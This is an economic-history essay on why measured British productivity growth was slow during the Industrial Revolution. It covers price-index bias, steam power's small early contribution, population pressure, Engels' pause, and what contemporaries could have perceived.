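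Antràs and Voth suggest another answer to Temin's argument. His version of the theory treats wages as a good guide to total manufacturing costs, but they found that capital became cheaper in Britain between 1770 and 1800 while wages rose. British hatters could have stayed competitive because their workshops and tools cost less to finance. This explanation is weaker after 1800, when by their own figures the cost of capital rose faster than wages.

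Temin was not persuaded and thought the simulation had some puzzling implications. The export record alone cannot settle the dispute, because whether it fits widespread or concentrated progress depends on the assumptions used. In any case, the dispute is about how widespread technical change was. Temin did not calculate TFP, and a little progress in hats, buttons and saddles would be compatible with a national growth rate well below 1%.

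### Better goods at the same price

The remaining possibility is that goods improved in ways the price indexes missed, which neither output counts nor incomes can rule out. A price index tracks the cost of a fixed list of goods. When a new product appears, the statistician has to decide how to add it, and the usual method is to treat the switch to the new product as if it made no difference to prices.

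Suppose a household spends a shilling a week on candles, then switches to a new kind of lamp that costs the same to run but gives four times as much light. The price of light has fallen by three-quarters, but the price index shows no change, because the household has replaced a shilling's worth of candles with a shilling's worth of lamp oil. Real output of lighting, which is spending divided by the price index, doesn't change either, although the household gets four times as much light. Counting physical quantities doesn't solve the problem, because a yard of better cloth still counts as one yard.

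New goods are also a problem because, as Berg and Hudson observe, they usually start out very expensive and then quickly become cheaper. Estimates that include a product only after it has become common miss the steepest fall in its price. Berg and Hudson thought this mattered a great deal in the eighteenth century, when much innovation consisted of new consumer goods, including small metal wares made with cheap alloys instead of precious metals.

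The best-known attempt to measure such an error is William Nordhaus's 1990s study of lighting. Nordhaus compared what people had paid for a given quantity of light, measured in lumens, from candles, gas jets and electric bulbs. He found that conventional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of roughly a thousand since 1800. Over about 190 years, that is an error of about 3.7% a year. Antràs and Voth cite his work as evidence that price indexes can miss product innovation altogether, a problem that could also affect their own results.

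Feinstein estimated that output per worker grew 1.3% a year in 1801–1830, while Crafts's figure for 1800–1830 is 0.31%. To bring back the old view of British growth, the price index for the entire economy would have to be wrong by a full percentage point a year for three decades, making true output in 1830 about 35% higher than estimated. But bread, coal and domestic service were much the same in 1830 as in 1800, so the error would have to be concentrated in other goods. If it affected only a quarter of the economy, it would have to be four points a year there, which is worse than Nordhaus's average for light. Most of the thousandfold error in lighting also built up later, with kerosene and electricity.

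The timing is another difficulty. For the years before 1800, the old and new estimates of productivity growth are close, at 0.3% and about 0.2% a year. To restore the old take-off, the error would have to be negligible until about 1800 and then jump to a full percentage point. Correcting a constant error would raise the growth estimates for both periods and leave the acceleration as mild as it is now.

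Even cotton, the most spectacular case, gives little reason to think the estimates understate growth, because its falling price is on record. Feinstein's index includes new information on the price of cotton cloth. The index would still miss any improvement in patterns, fineness or variety beyond the standard piece.

A smaller error is much harder to dismiss. If prices for a tenth of British output were as badly measured as those for light, true growth would be about 0.37 percentage points a year higher than recorded. That is far too little to support Rostow's take-off, but it would more than double the recorded growth of output per worker. Unmeasured improvements in quality therefore cannot turn slow growth into fast growth on any plausible assumption, but they could easily be as large as the growth that historians have measured. No study of Britain in this period has priced enough goods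 the way Nordhaus priced light to show whether they were that large.

### Is TFP a measure of technology?

Even perfect figures for output and prices would be a poor guide to which industries were changing their technology. Berg and Hudson quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr's observation that some slow-growing industries were mechanising and moving into factories, among them wool, soap, candles and, after 1801, paper. Building and coal mining grew at a respectable rate with techniques that remained almost entirely manual.

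TFP is a better guide to technological change than output growth because it accounts for added inputs, such as the extra miners a colliery hired. But it measures technology accurately only under conditions that Georgian Britain did not meet. Berg and Hudson list several, including perfect competition, constant returns to scale and full employment. Many southern farm labourers had no work for part of the year, and a mill owner with few rivals could charge more than his costs justified. Antràs and Voth accept that imperfect competition and increasing returns would bias their figures, but note that the same problems would bias output-based figures by the same amount. This is a fair defence of their method against the alternative, but it also means that agreement between the two sets of figures does not rule out this bias.

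TFP growth may also lag behind invention. Harley describes Mokyr's view that the whole period from the 1760s to the 1830s was one of disequilibrium, in which manufacturers adopted the new machines gradually because they had to pay for them out of past profits. On that view, low TFP growth reflects how slowly firms could install the inventions and is little guide to their quality. Harley thinks this seriously distorts the British case by giving too much weight to factory technology in a country that was already rich and industrial by 1750. But a historian could accept his objection to Mokyr's account of growth and still doubt that TFP is a good way to date an invention.

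Patents offer a measure of innovation that doesn't depend on estimates of national output. Crafts cites a study by Alessandro Nuvolari and Valentina Tartari, who ranked English patents from 1702 to 1841 using a measure similar to citation counts. Half of the most important patents, the top 0.5%, had appeared by 1794, while half of all patents came after 1823. The major inventions came early, when measured productivity was hardly growing, and the many smaller improvements followed a generation later, shortly before TFP growth rose above half a percent a year.

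## Why did famous inventions add so little to growth?

The new machines made some goods much cheaper. According to *British and European industrialization* (Harley 2013), coarse cotton yarn cost only about a third as much in the early nineteenth century as it had around 1750, thanks to Arkwright's water frame, and the price of finer yarn fell much further. But few British workers spun cotton, and cheaper yarn did not make bakers or ploughmen more productive.

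### The arithmetic of small sectors

A sector's effect on national productivity growth is its weight in the economy multiplied by its own improvement. Crafts notes that textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of all workers even in 1851. Suppose that these workers each produced as much as the average, that their output per worker rose by 3% a year, and that nobody else's rose at all. National output per worker would then grow by:

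**0.134 × 3 = 0.40% a year**

That is about the rate Britain achieved between 1770 and 1830. The calculation uses the share from 1851, after decades of factory building. Output per worker in these industries would have had to rise by nearly 10% a year, doubling every seven or eight years, to produce the 1.3% national growth that Feinstein calculated for 1801–1830.

The same multiplication works for TFP, but the weight is the sector's sales divided by GDP, known as its Domar weight. Economists use sales because a mill that becomes 1% more efficient makes 1% more yarn from the same labour, machines and raw cotton, so the gain is worth 1% of its sales. The weights of all sectors add up to more than one because yarn is counted once when the spinner sells it and again as part of the weaver's cloth.

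In 1981 the economic historian D. N. McCloskey estimated how much individual industries added to national productivity growth in 1780–1860. In the version Temin later printed, cotton added 0.18 percentage points a year, shipping 0.14, canals and railways 0.09, woollen and worsted cloth 0.09, and iron 0.02, for a total of 0.52. McCloskey took the growth of total output from Deane and Cole, which implied national productivity growth of 1.19% a year. Farming accounted for 0.12 points, which left 0.55 for the rest of the economy. Harley recalls that McCloskey concluded that technical change had become pervasive. Crafts then repeated the calculation with his own lower estimate of national productivity growth, 0.71%. He kept the same figures for the individual industries, so the contribution of the rest of the economy fell from 0.55 points to 0.07.

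On these revised figures, the famous industries and transport supplied nearly three-quarters of British productivity growth. In a companion study to his work on steam, Crafts found that new technology, including the machines that embodied it, explained the entire acceleration in labour productivity. The inventions' contribution looks small only when compared with historians' earlier, higher estimates of growth. The 0.07 points for everything else were calculated as a remainder, so they are less certain.

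Even the cotton industry was only partly mechanised. Machines could spin long before they could weave well, so cheap yarn created more work for handloom weavers. Crafts cites figures showing that their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, before power looms cut it to 43,000 by 1850.

### What steam contributed

Steam had the potential to affect far more of the economy, because an engine can drain a mine, turn a mill or pull a train. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to measure how much it added. He used John Kanefsky's estimates that British steam power grew from 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800 and 165,000 in 1830. Despite this growth, steam engines were still only about 1.5% of the capital stock in 1830 and earned 0.4% of national income. Crafts later gave steam power a Domar weight of 1.7%.

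With so small a weight, even very fast improvement would have made little difference. If TFP in steam power had been growing by 5% a year in 1830, it would have added:

**0.017 × 5 = 0.085 percentage points a year**

TFP in steam power would have had to grow by 59% a year to add one percentage point to annual economic growth. The weight given to steam in this calculation may be too high. A horsepower in a Manchester mill cost about £20.40 a year, including coal, labour, interest and depreciation. At that price, 165,000 horsepower cost £3.4 million a year, or roughly 1% of a GDP of around £310 million at 1850s prices.

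Steam also raised output per worker through capital deepening. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying this by steam's share of national income gives:

**0.004 × 3.9 = 0.016 percentage points a year**

To estimate steam's contribution to TFP growth, Crafts calculated how much the economy saved as steam power became cheaper. In these thirty years he found savings only in Cornwall, where better engines were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year by the early 1830s. That was about 0.02% of GDP, or less than 0.001 percentage points of growth a year over three decades. Steam's total contribution was therefore about 0.02 points a year, roughly a fifteenth of the growth in British output per worker.

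The same method gives much larger savings later. In the prices of 1900, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Saving £3.90 on each of 9.66 million horsepower comes to £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which is about 0.05 points a year over forty years. Adding capital deepening, railways and steamships, Crafts estimated steam's contributions to the growth of labour productivity as follows, in percentage points a year:

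| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked in 1850–1870, nearly a century after Watt's patent of 1769. Railways account for most of the jump after 1830, because investors built them so fast. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 railway capital equaled 30% of GDP.

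Some economists would count only the TFP part of a technology's contribution as a true gain. Robert Fogel, who studied American railways, argued that without the new technology, investors would have earned the normal return on something else. On that view, steam's contribution in 1850–1870 falls by about half, to 0.21 points, and its contribution in 1800–1830 almost disappears.

Two later works quote these results in ways that need correcting or at least checking. In his 2019 growth accounts, Crafts wrote that steam had raised labour productivity growth by 0.003 points a year and TFP growth by 0.014 points between 1760 and 1830. He appears to have reversed the labels. In the 2004 estimates, TFP in steam power contributed 0.005 points a year for the first forty years and 0.001 for the next thirty, and capital deepening contributed 0.004 and 0.02. Averaged over the seventy years:

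**TFP alone: (40 × 0.005 + 30 × 0.001) ÷ 70 = 0.003**

**TFP and capital deepening: (40 × 0.009 + 30 × 0.021) ÷ 70 = 0.014**

The larger number must therefore be the contribution to labour productivity, which includes the contribution of TFP.

Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) cites the same article for the claim that steam accounted for two-fifths of labour productivity growth in 1850–1870. The article's figure is 0.41 percentage points, not a share of growth. Steam's share was probably smaller than two-fifths. Crafts reports that in 1856–1873 output per worker grew about 1.3% a year on older estimates and output per hour grew 2.06% a year on newer ones, which would put steam's share between a fifth and a third.

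### Why steam spread slowly

Thomas Newcomen developed the first practical steam engine early in the eighteenth century. It burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, which made sense at a coal mine, where fuel cost almost nothing, or in a Cornish tin or copper mine valuable enough to justify the expense. Watt's engine needed only 12.5 pounds, but coal was still a heavy cost anywhere far from a pit. In 1800, mines used nearly half of Britain's steam power.

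Mill owners could also drive machinery with water. Water supplied 120,000 horsepower in 1800, more than three times as much as steam, and steam did not catch up until around 1830. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, a conference paper, finds that water remained the cheapest source of power throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But a large waterwheel needs a fall in the river, and once one mill uses that fall, its neighbours need another site. Steam became attractive as industries outgrew the good sites and as better engines narrowed the difference in cost.

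For a long time that difference hardly narrowed. In the Manchester mills that Crafts used as his benchmark, a horsepower cost £20.40 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830. Since other prices dropped over that period, steam power had if anything become slightly more expensive in real terms. The annual cost per horsepower then fell to £13.40 in 1850 and £8.00 in 1870.

Watt's engines used low-pressure steam. High-pressure steam can keep pushing a piston as it expands, so it does more work for each pound of coal. Arthur Woolf and other engineers pioneered high-pressure engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there. Lancashire's cotton manufacturers did not adopt them because their coal was cheap, the new engines cost more to install, and spinning mills needed steady, reliable power. High pressure also required better boilers, and a suitable one, the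 Lancashire boiler, was not available until the early 1840s.

Engineers also lacked an adequate theory until around 1850, when progress in the science of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel. They then put much more effort into using high pressure. The best engines used 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour by the middle of the century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth century. Fuel mattered even more at sea, because coal took up space that could have held cargo. Early steamships burned 10 pounds per horsepower-hour. By 1870 they burned about a quarter of that, but they still could not profitably make voyages of more than about 3,500 miles.

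Crafts's calculation leaves out any inventions that steam prompted in other industries, so it could understate steam's contribution. This omission probably matters little before 1850, since G. N. von Tunzelmann found that inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Arkwright's water frame is one example.

### Did historians undercount the engines?

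The main recent challenge is about how many engines there were and whether anything could have replaced them. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, points out that historians relied heavily on returns from factory inspectors, who until 1860 covered only textile mills. He compiled his own list of engines in Suffolk, a farming county. The inspectors' return for 1850 recorded three engines there, with a total of 17 horsepower. Bottomley found 66, with 697 horsepower on the same rating. Scaling up from Suffolk, he estimates that the United Kingdom had 60% more steam power in 1870 than Kanefsky thought.

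He also rejects the assumption that other power sources could always have done the same work at a higher cost. In 1858 the market town of Bury St Edmunds was advised that its river did not fall far enough to power the pumping of drinking water, so it installed a steam engine of only about 8 horsepower. Comparing costs understates the value of an engine if people could not have done the work without steam.

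This objection is serious for the later figures but affects those for 1760–1830 much less. Kanefsky's estimate for 1800 rests on a list of individual engines, much like Bottomley's own, and Bottomley accepts it as secure. Bottomley found only 16 engines in all of Suffolk as late as 1837. The figure for 1830 is weaker because Kanefsky had to interpolate it. If it is too low by the full 60%, steam capital would have earned about 0.64% of income instead of 0.4%, and horsepower per worker would have grown by 5.4% a year instead of 3.9%. Capital deepening would then have contributed 0.035 points a year, which is about twice the original estimate but still almost nothing.

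In an older estimate, von Tunzelmann calculated that replacing every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 would have cost only 0.2% of national income. He counted 1,330 engines built during the eighteenth century, but historians now think there were about 2,500. Doubling his result still gives less than half a percent. His assumption that replacements existed is harder to test for these years. If steam was indispensable anywhere before 1830, it was probably in deep mines, and nobody has measured how much coal and metal Britain would have lost without it.

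Steam power in Suffolk doubled every six or seven years from the late 1830s, before high-pressure engines were common in industry. Bottomley attributes this growth to better coastal shipping, which brought cheaper coal. High-pressure engines therefore cannot fully explain the spread of steam, at least in places far from the coalfields. In Lancashire, where coal was already cheap, the efficiency and price of the engines must have mattered more.

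### More people on the same land

While inventors were raising productivity, population growth was pulling it down. In the growth account by Crafts that includes land, capital per worker grew by 0.4% a year in 1800–1830, while land per worker shrank by 1.2%. With weights of 0.25 for capital and 0.15 for land, the growth of output per worker was:

**(0.25 × 0.4) − (0.15 × 1.2) + 0.38 = 0.30% a year**

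The last term on the left is TFP growth. The decline in land per worker subtracted 0.18 points a year, almost half of what TFP growth contributed.

The same pressure lies behind the estimate by Crafts that, under the conditions of earlier centuries, population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. After the Black Death killed over a third of the English population in the fourteenth century, Harley notes, real wages rose dramatically, and they fell almost all the way back once numbers recovered. By 1820 Britain had about 35% more people than the older economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts and Terence Mills had estimated that each extra 1% of population cut real wages by about 0.7%, which gives:

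**35 × 0.7 = 24.5%**

Real wages rose, and by 1820 they were about 50% higher than the older pattern implied. For this reason, Crafts suggests in his 2021 survey that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome.

The fall of a quarter is a rough estimate and may well be too large. Compounding the 0.7% effect instead of multiplying it gives a fall of 19%. In the growth account, which gives labour a weight of 0.60, adding 35% more workers to the same land and capital lowers output per worker by only about 11%. The population might also have been smaller, because falling wages could have led couples to marry later and have fewer children.

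Machines also explain only part of the difference between the predicted fall and the actual rise. Harley attributes much of it to productive farming and well-developed markets, which Britain had before the Industrial Revolution. Even so, all of these calculations imply that part of the gain from higher productivity went into supporting a larger population at roughly the old standard of living. Growth in output per worker leaves that part out.

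War and weather may also have held growth back. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, an article from ITIF, an American think tank that favours rapid technological change, mentions Britain's debts from the Napoleonic Wars and repeated poor harvests but does not estimate either effect. Interest on the debt largely moved money from British taxpayers to British lenders, which does not in itself reduce output. Government borrowing could have slowed growth by absorbing savings that would otherwise have paid for machines and buildings. But even if the capital stock had grown one percentage point faster in 1800–1830, output would have grown only 0.25 points faster. Bad harvests could cut output sharply in one year, but they would have lowered the growth rate over the thirty years only if they were worse or more frequent at the end than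 at the beginning.

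## Could people at the time see that an economic revolution was under way?

Nobody in 1800 had GDP figures. MeasuringWorth's *What Was the U.K. GDP Then?* dates the idea of measuring GDP to the middle of the twentieth century, and the British government's official series begins with 1948. Broadberry and van Leeuwen produced the first annual series for 1700–1870 only in 2010. Historians therefore worked out long afterwards that growth during the Industrial Revolution had been slow. People living through it had to judge the economy from other evidence.

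Taxation produced the nearest thing to national accounts. Thompson (2012), in *The first income tax, political arithmetic, and the measurement of economic growth*, describes how the income tax of 1799 revived interest in estimating national income, and stresses how fragile the estimates were. William Pitt, the prime minister who proposed the tax, put national income at £125 million, while his contemporary Henry Beeke put it at £209–217 million. British output was then growing at about 1.5% a year, so the gap between the two figures equalled more than thirty years of growth, and nobody could have used such estimates to tell slow growth from fast.

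### Cotton, exports and towns

The earliest clear sign was the fall in the time it took to spin cotton. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that hand spinners in the early eighteenth century needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780. Larger mules needed 1,000 hours around 1790, and power-assisted mules needed 300 by about 1795. The labour required had fallen by more than 99%, but cotton made up only about 1% of GDP in the early 1780s, rising to 4–5% in 1805–1807 and 7–8% in 1811–1813.

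Trade figures showed the boom too, because customs officers recorded imports and exports. Annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Cotton goods rose from 6% of Britain's exports in 1784–1786 (£0.8 million of £12.7 million) to 42% in 1814–1816 (£18.7 million of £44.4 million), accounting for more than half of the growth in exports. Someone reading these figures in 1815 could easily have concluded that all of British industry was growing rapidly. Deane and Cole came close to that mistake a century and a half later, when they used foreign trade to estimate the growth of manufacturing.

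Towns also grew quickly. Between 1801 and 1831, Bradford grew from 29,000 people to 77,000, Huddersfield from 15,000 to 34,000 and Leeds from 53,000 to 123,000. Leeds grew by 2.8% a year and Bradford by 3.3%, far above the national rate. These towns are in Yorkshire, not around Manchester as Acemoglu and Johnson have it, and they depended mainly on wool, so their growth is evidence that the upheaval extended beyond cotton.

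### Patents

Growth in the number of English patents sped up well before the cotton boom. It rose from about half a percent a year before 1757 to about 3.6% a year afterwards, enough to double the number roughly every twenty years. The economic historian Richard Sullivan took this as a sign that technical progress had suddenly accelerated. Because the patents came from a wide range of industries, he also thought they supported the older picture of a broad revolution.

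Nuvolari and Tartari (2011), in *Bennet Woodcroft and the value of English patents, 1617–1841*, doubt that a simple count of patents can support such a strong conclusion. Officials registered patents without checking that the inventions worked, although the price, which was more than an average household earned in a year, should have discouraged people with worthless ideas. Other researchers examined 2,010 British steam patents from the nineteenth century and found that 365 were for perpetual motion machines or other devices that could not work. Sellers of medicines often bought patents as advertising, and many useful inventions never received a patent.

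Nuvolari and Tartari estimated the importance of the 9,210 patents granted between 1617 and 1841 by counting how often technical and legal publications referred to each one, then adjusting the counts for differences between periods. Watt's patent for the separate condenser, his main improvement to the steam engine, had about twenty references, while nearly a quarter of all patents had none. The highest-scoring patents came from fewer industries than patents in general, which fits the Crafts-Harley view. They also came about a generation before patents for smaller improvements surged in the 1820s.

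People at the time could hardly have seen this pattern. Until 1852, descriptions of patented inventions were kept in three separate London offices with no effective catalogue, and even inventors struggled to find out what others had patented. The list of references that Nuvolari and Tartari used first appeared in 1855. It drew partly on books and journals written decades after the patents, so it reflects importance that had become obvious by then. A contemporary could have counted patents and noticed the rise after 1757, but would have had trouble distinguishing important inventions, such as Watt's condenser, from worthless ones, such as perpetual motion machines.

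### Jobs

Most of the shift of workers from farming into industry was over before the Industrial Revolution, so anyone who had watched for that shift in national figures would have missed the revolution. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, estimates that manufacturing and construction employed 30% of men in 1601 and 43% in 1701, and that the share then stayed almost flat until 1900. Men moved into industry during the seventeenth century, when goods were made with hand tools and making more of them required more workers. Machines later let industry expand without taking a larger share of the workforce. Textiles employed about 11% of men at the start of the eighteenth century, and that share fell as output soared.

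Farming's share of the workforce kept falling, to 36% by 1801 on Deane and Cole's figures. But if industry's share stayed flat, the workers who left farming must on balance have gone into services, transport and mining. Shaw-Taylor's figures cover only men, so they leave out most of the workers in spinning, which was mostly women's work and was the first to be mechanised. The Economic History Society's *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911* combines the figures for men with estimates for women. It concludes that output per worker in manufacturing grew twice as fast as Crafts and Broadberry had estimated, but this does not by itself change the estimate of growth in the whole economy.

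Between 1761 and 1817, industry's share of male jobs barely changed nationally, but it rose in the Midlands and the North West and fell in much of the country. A traveller could have seen industry booming in Lancashire and decaying in parts of the south, though no one at the time could have calculated the national average.

### The handloom weavers

Cotton weavers gained from the new machines at first and suffered from them later. The spinning mills made yarn cheap, and weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands of people took it up, many of them former spinners. By 1820 there were 240,000 handloom weavers, but their pay had peaked long before that. Crafts puts it at 75 pence a week in 1770, 276 pence in 1805 and 75 pence again in 1830, at 240 pence to the pound.

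The timing of the fall in handloom weavers' pay suggests that the power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame, was only part of the cause. In the series they use, weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, but Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. The early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s a power loom could do the work of up to seven and a half handlooms, but even at that speed, the power looms of 1820 would have woven less than a third of the cloth if each handloom weaver worked one loom. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in pay, since the number of handloom weavers rose by about 30% between 1806 and 1820. Power looms then made recovery impossible, and at least 100,000 were in use by 1833.

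Employment was a very poor indicator of what was coming. There were still 200,000–250,000 handloom weavers in the early 1830s, although their pay had been falling for 25 years. Weavers stayed in the trade and accepted lower pay because they had few other options. Cotton factories did not hire on a large scale until the 1820s, and some weavers disliked factory discipline. In 1835, a parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's earnings could buy. Averaged across the four, a week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

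The weavers' distress may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the leading economists of the time, about machinery. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* saying that his opinion had changed considerably. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) states as fact that he changed his mind after seeing the weavers' wages collapse. Acemoglu and Johnson more cautiously note that Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting loudly, but they admit that nobody has found the moment when he was persuaded.

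### Engels' pause

Other workers fared better than the weavers, but for a long time they gained little from the new machines. By Crafts's figures, average real earnings rose by less than 5% between 1800 and 1830. War and bad harvests moved prices so much from year to year that few workers could have noticed such a small gain.

Historians dispute whether others were getting rich at workers' expense. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared the standard estimates and found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen attributes the gap to the need for capital. New technology made machines and buildings more profitable, but investment came mainly from profits and rents, so property owners' incomes had to rise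 before the country could build enough of them. Investment had caught up by the mid-nineteenth century, and between 1840 and 1900 real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

Crafts recalculated both numbers. He found that Allen's own sources imply a 39% rise in output per worker, and the newer GDP estimates give almost the same figure. Allen's preferred cost-of-living index gives an 18% rise in real wages instead of 12%. Output per worker still rose more than real wages, but the gap was smaller, and by 1850 it had nearly closed.

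The larger disagreement is about labour's share of national income. If real wages grow more slowly than output per worker, labour's share falls, but only if wages and output are both adjusted with the same price index. Allen adjusted wages with the prices of what workers bought, mainly food, fuel, clothing and rent. Crafts used the prices of everything that Britain produced, including exported cotton cloth, which was becoming much cheaper. Both start from a labour share of 55.8% in 1800. With Crafts's index, the share in 1840 is:

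**55.8 × (139.8 ÷ 104.2) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 59.2%**

The first bracket is the growth of real wages since 1800 and the second is the growth of output per worker. Putting Crafts's cost-of-living series into the first bracket instead gives:

**55.8 × (127.1 ÷ 109.3) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 51.3%**

Allen's figure for the 1840s is 49.0%, so the choice of index accounts for most of the disagreement. Crafts is right that calculating labour's share requires matching indexes. Allen had partly anticipated the problem by also checking the share in money values. That check showed a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but it relied on Deane and Cole's old estimates of national income.

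If Crafts is right, workers kept their share of income but spent much of it on goods that had not become cheaper. Profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, mostly at the expense of landlords. Other historians' wage estimates are more optimistic, and two of them show real earnings rising by 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, which would leave almost no pause in wage growth to explain. In the debate about AI, Frey treats the pause as a warning, while ITIF calls it contested at best. The weavers' losses are beyond dispute, and a stable share for workers as a whole would not have helped them.

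### What the economists expected

Ricardo changed his mind about who would benefit from machines, but he still thought, as Adam Smith and Thomas Malthus did, that growth would eventually stop. The historian E. A. Wrigley explains their reasoning in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*. Nearly everything people made came from the land, including food, wool, leather and timber, and ironmasters needed forests for charcoal. Labour and capital could grow, but the supply of land was fixed. A growing economy would have to farm worse soil or work good soil harder, so each extra worker or pound of investment would add less. Better methods could delay the end of growth but not prevent it. Smith expected that a country which had gone as far as its soil and position allowed would have low wages and low profits.

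Wrigley concludes that the Industrial Revolution was "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". In his view, the argument made by economists of the time held for every economy they knew, but they wrongly assumed that energy would always come from plants grown each year, as food, fodder or firewood. According to his estimates, set out in a VoxEU column, coal already supplied half of all energy in England and Wales by 1700–1709 and nearly four-fifths by 1800–1809. Without coal, making iron on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering the whole of Britain in trees.

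Smith, Malthus and Ricardo could all see coal burning in London fireplaces, and by the end of the seventeenth century the coal trade already took up about half of the merchant fleet's tonnage. But they had no reason to think that coal would free production in general from its dependence on land. Coal could heat houses and dye vats, but people still relied on muscle, wind and water for most other work. Steam engines could turn coal into motion, but even in 1830 they were a tiny part of the economy.

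The classical economists can be read as less pessimistic than this. On that reading, they saw growth as the normal state of a well-governed country, and its end as so remote that it was mainly a theoretical device. But Ricardo and Malthus had a testable expectation about wages. They thought that any rise in living standards would lead to more births, which would push wages back down. Crafts's figures fit that forecast well for 1800–1830, when real earnings grew by 0.15% a year, and badly for 1830–1860, when they grew by 1.01%. An economist who checked the theory in 1830 would have found little wrong with it.

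### Which signs came early?

The best early evidence came from measures closely tied to the machines. By 1795 a cotton spinner could know that yarn took less than a hundredth of the labour it once had, and by 1815 the change was plain in exports and in the size of northern towns. Weavers' pay fell long before employment in their trade did. Average wages and the national mix of jobs showed almost no sign of the change before 1830, and GDP would have shown little more if anyone had measured it.

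None of the early signs could show that the whole economy was about to change. A boom in one industry looks much the same whether it will spread or fade, and the evidence that this one was spreading, such as the surge in smaller patents in the 1820s, came two generations after the first spinning machines. Historians also know to examine cotton, whereas an observer in 1785 would have had to pick it out of dozens of other trades when it was about 1% of GDP.

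## When did British growth speed up, and why did it last?

British output per hour grew by 0.29% a year between 1800 and 1830, by 1.11% between 1830 and 1856, and by 2.06% between 1856 and 1873. Growth then slowed to about 1% a year until the First World War. The fastest growth came 87 to 104 years after James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769. At these rates, output per hour rose by about a fifth in the seventy years before 1830 and by nearly 90% in the forty-three years after.

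The growth accounts Crafts published in 2019 show where the acceleration came from. All figures are in percent a year, and the last two columns add up to growth in output per hour.

| Period | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour | Capital deepening | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 0.32 | 2.06 | 0.72 | 1.34 |
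| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

Growth sped up first because of investment and then because of gains in efficiency. Capital deepening, or more capital per worker, accounts for two-thirds of the increase in growth after 1830, when investors were building the railways. Total factor productivity (TFP), a measure of efficiency, accounts for almost all of the further increase after 1856.

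Total output grew no faster after 1856 than before, but output per hour grew faster because people worked much shorter weeks. The number of people in work grew by about 0.9% a year in 1856–1873, so output per worker grew by only about 1.5% a year, compared with roughly 1% in the previous period. Producing the same output in less time is a real gain, but growth in output per worker accelerated much less than growth in output per hour.

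Even after the slowdown of the 1870s, output per hour grew more than three times as fast as it had in 1800–1830. It grew faster than ever in 1950–1973, at 3.74% a year. Earlier bursts of invention had not led to such sustained growth, so historians have to explain why this one did.

### A new method of invention

Medieval and early modern Europe had many important inventions. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), written for the economics prize that Joel Mokyr shared that year, mentions heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press. Yet incomes in England and Sweden rose and fell between 1300 and 1700 with almost no lasting growth.

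Mokyr bases his explanation on two kinds of useful knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for making something work, such as a recipe or a drawing. Propositional knowledge explains why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen mostly knew how to make things work but not why they worked, so they could not easily tell which improvements were worth trying. Scholars developed theories with little reference to workshops. Closer contact let each group build on the other's results. For example, once people understood that oxygen removes carbon from molten pig iron, they could improve steelmaking deliberately.

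The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that the age had invented the method of invention, by which he meant ways of turning a scientific idea into a usable product. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, borrows the phrase and adds that the method needed people who could build the product. Britain had unusually many skilled artisans, and their skills had been improving for generations. The real price of English watches fell by an average of 1.3% a year between 1685 and 1810, about four-fifths in total, as watchmakers divided the work more finely and learned from experience.

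A new method of invention matters because other sources of growth run out. If a country removes its trade barriers and income rises by 10% over a decade, growth is about one percentage point higher for that decade, but afterwards there are no barriers left to remove. Adding more machines of the same kind also brings smaller and smaller gains. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) calls this "the curse of concavity" and says it is more controversial whether it also applies to technological progress.

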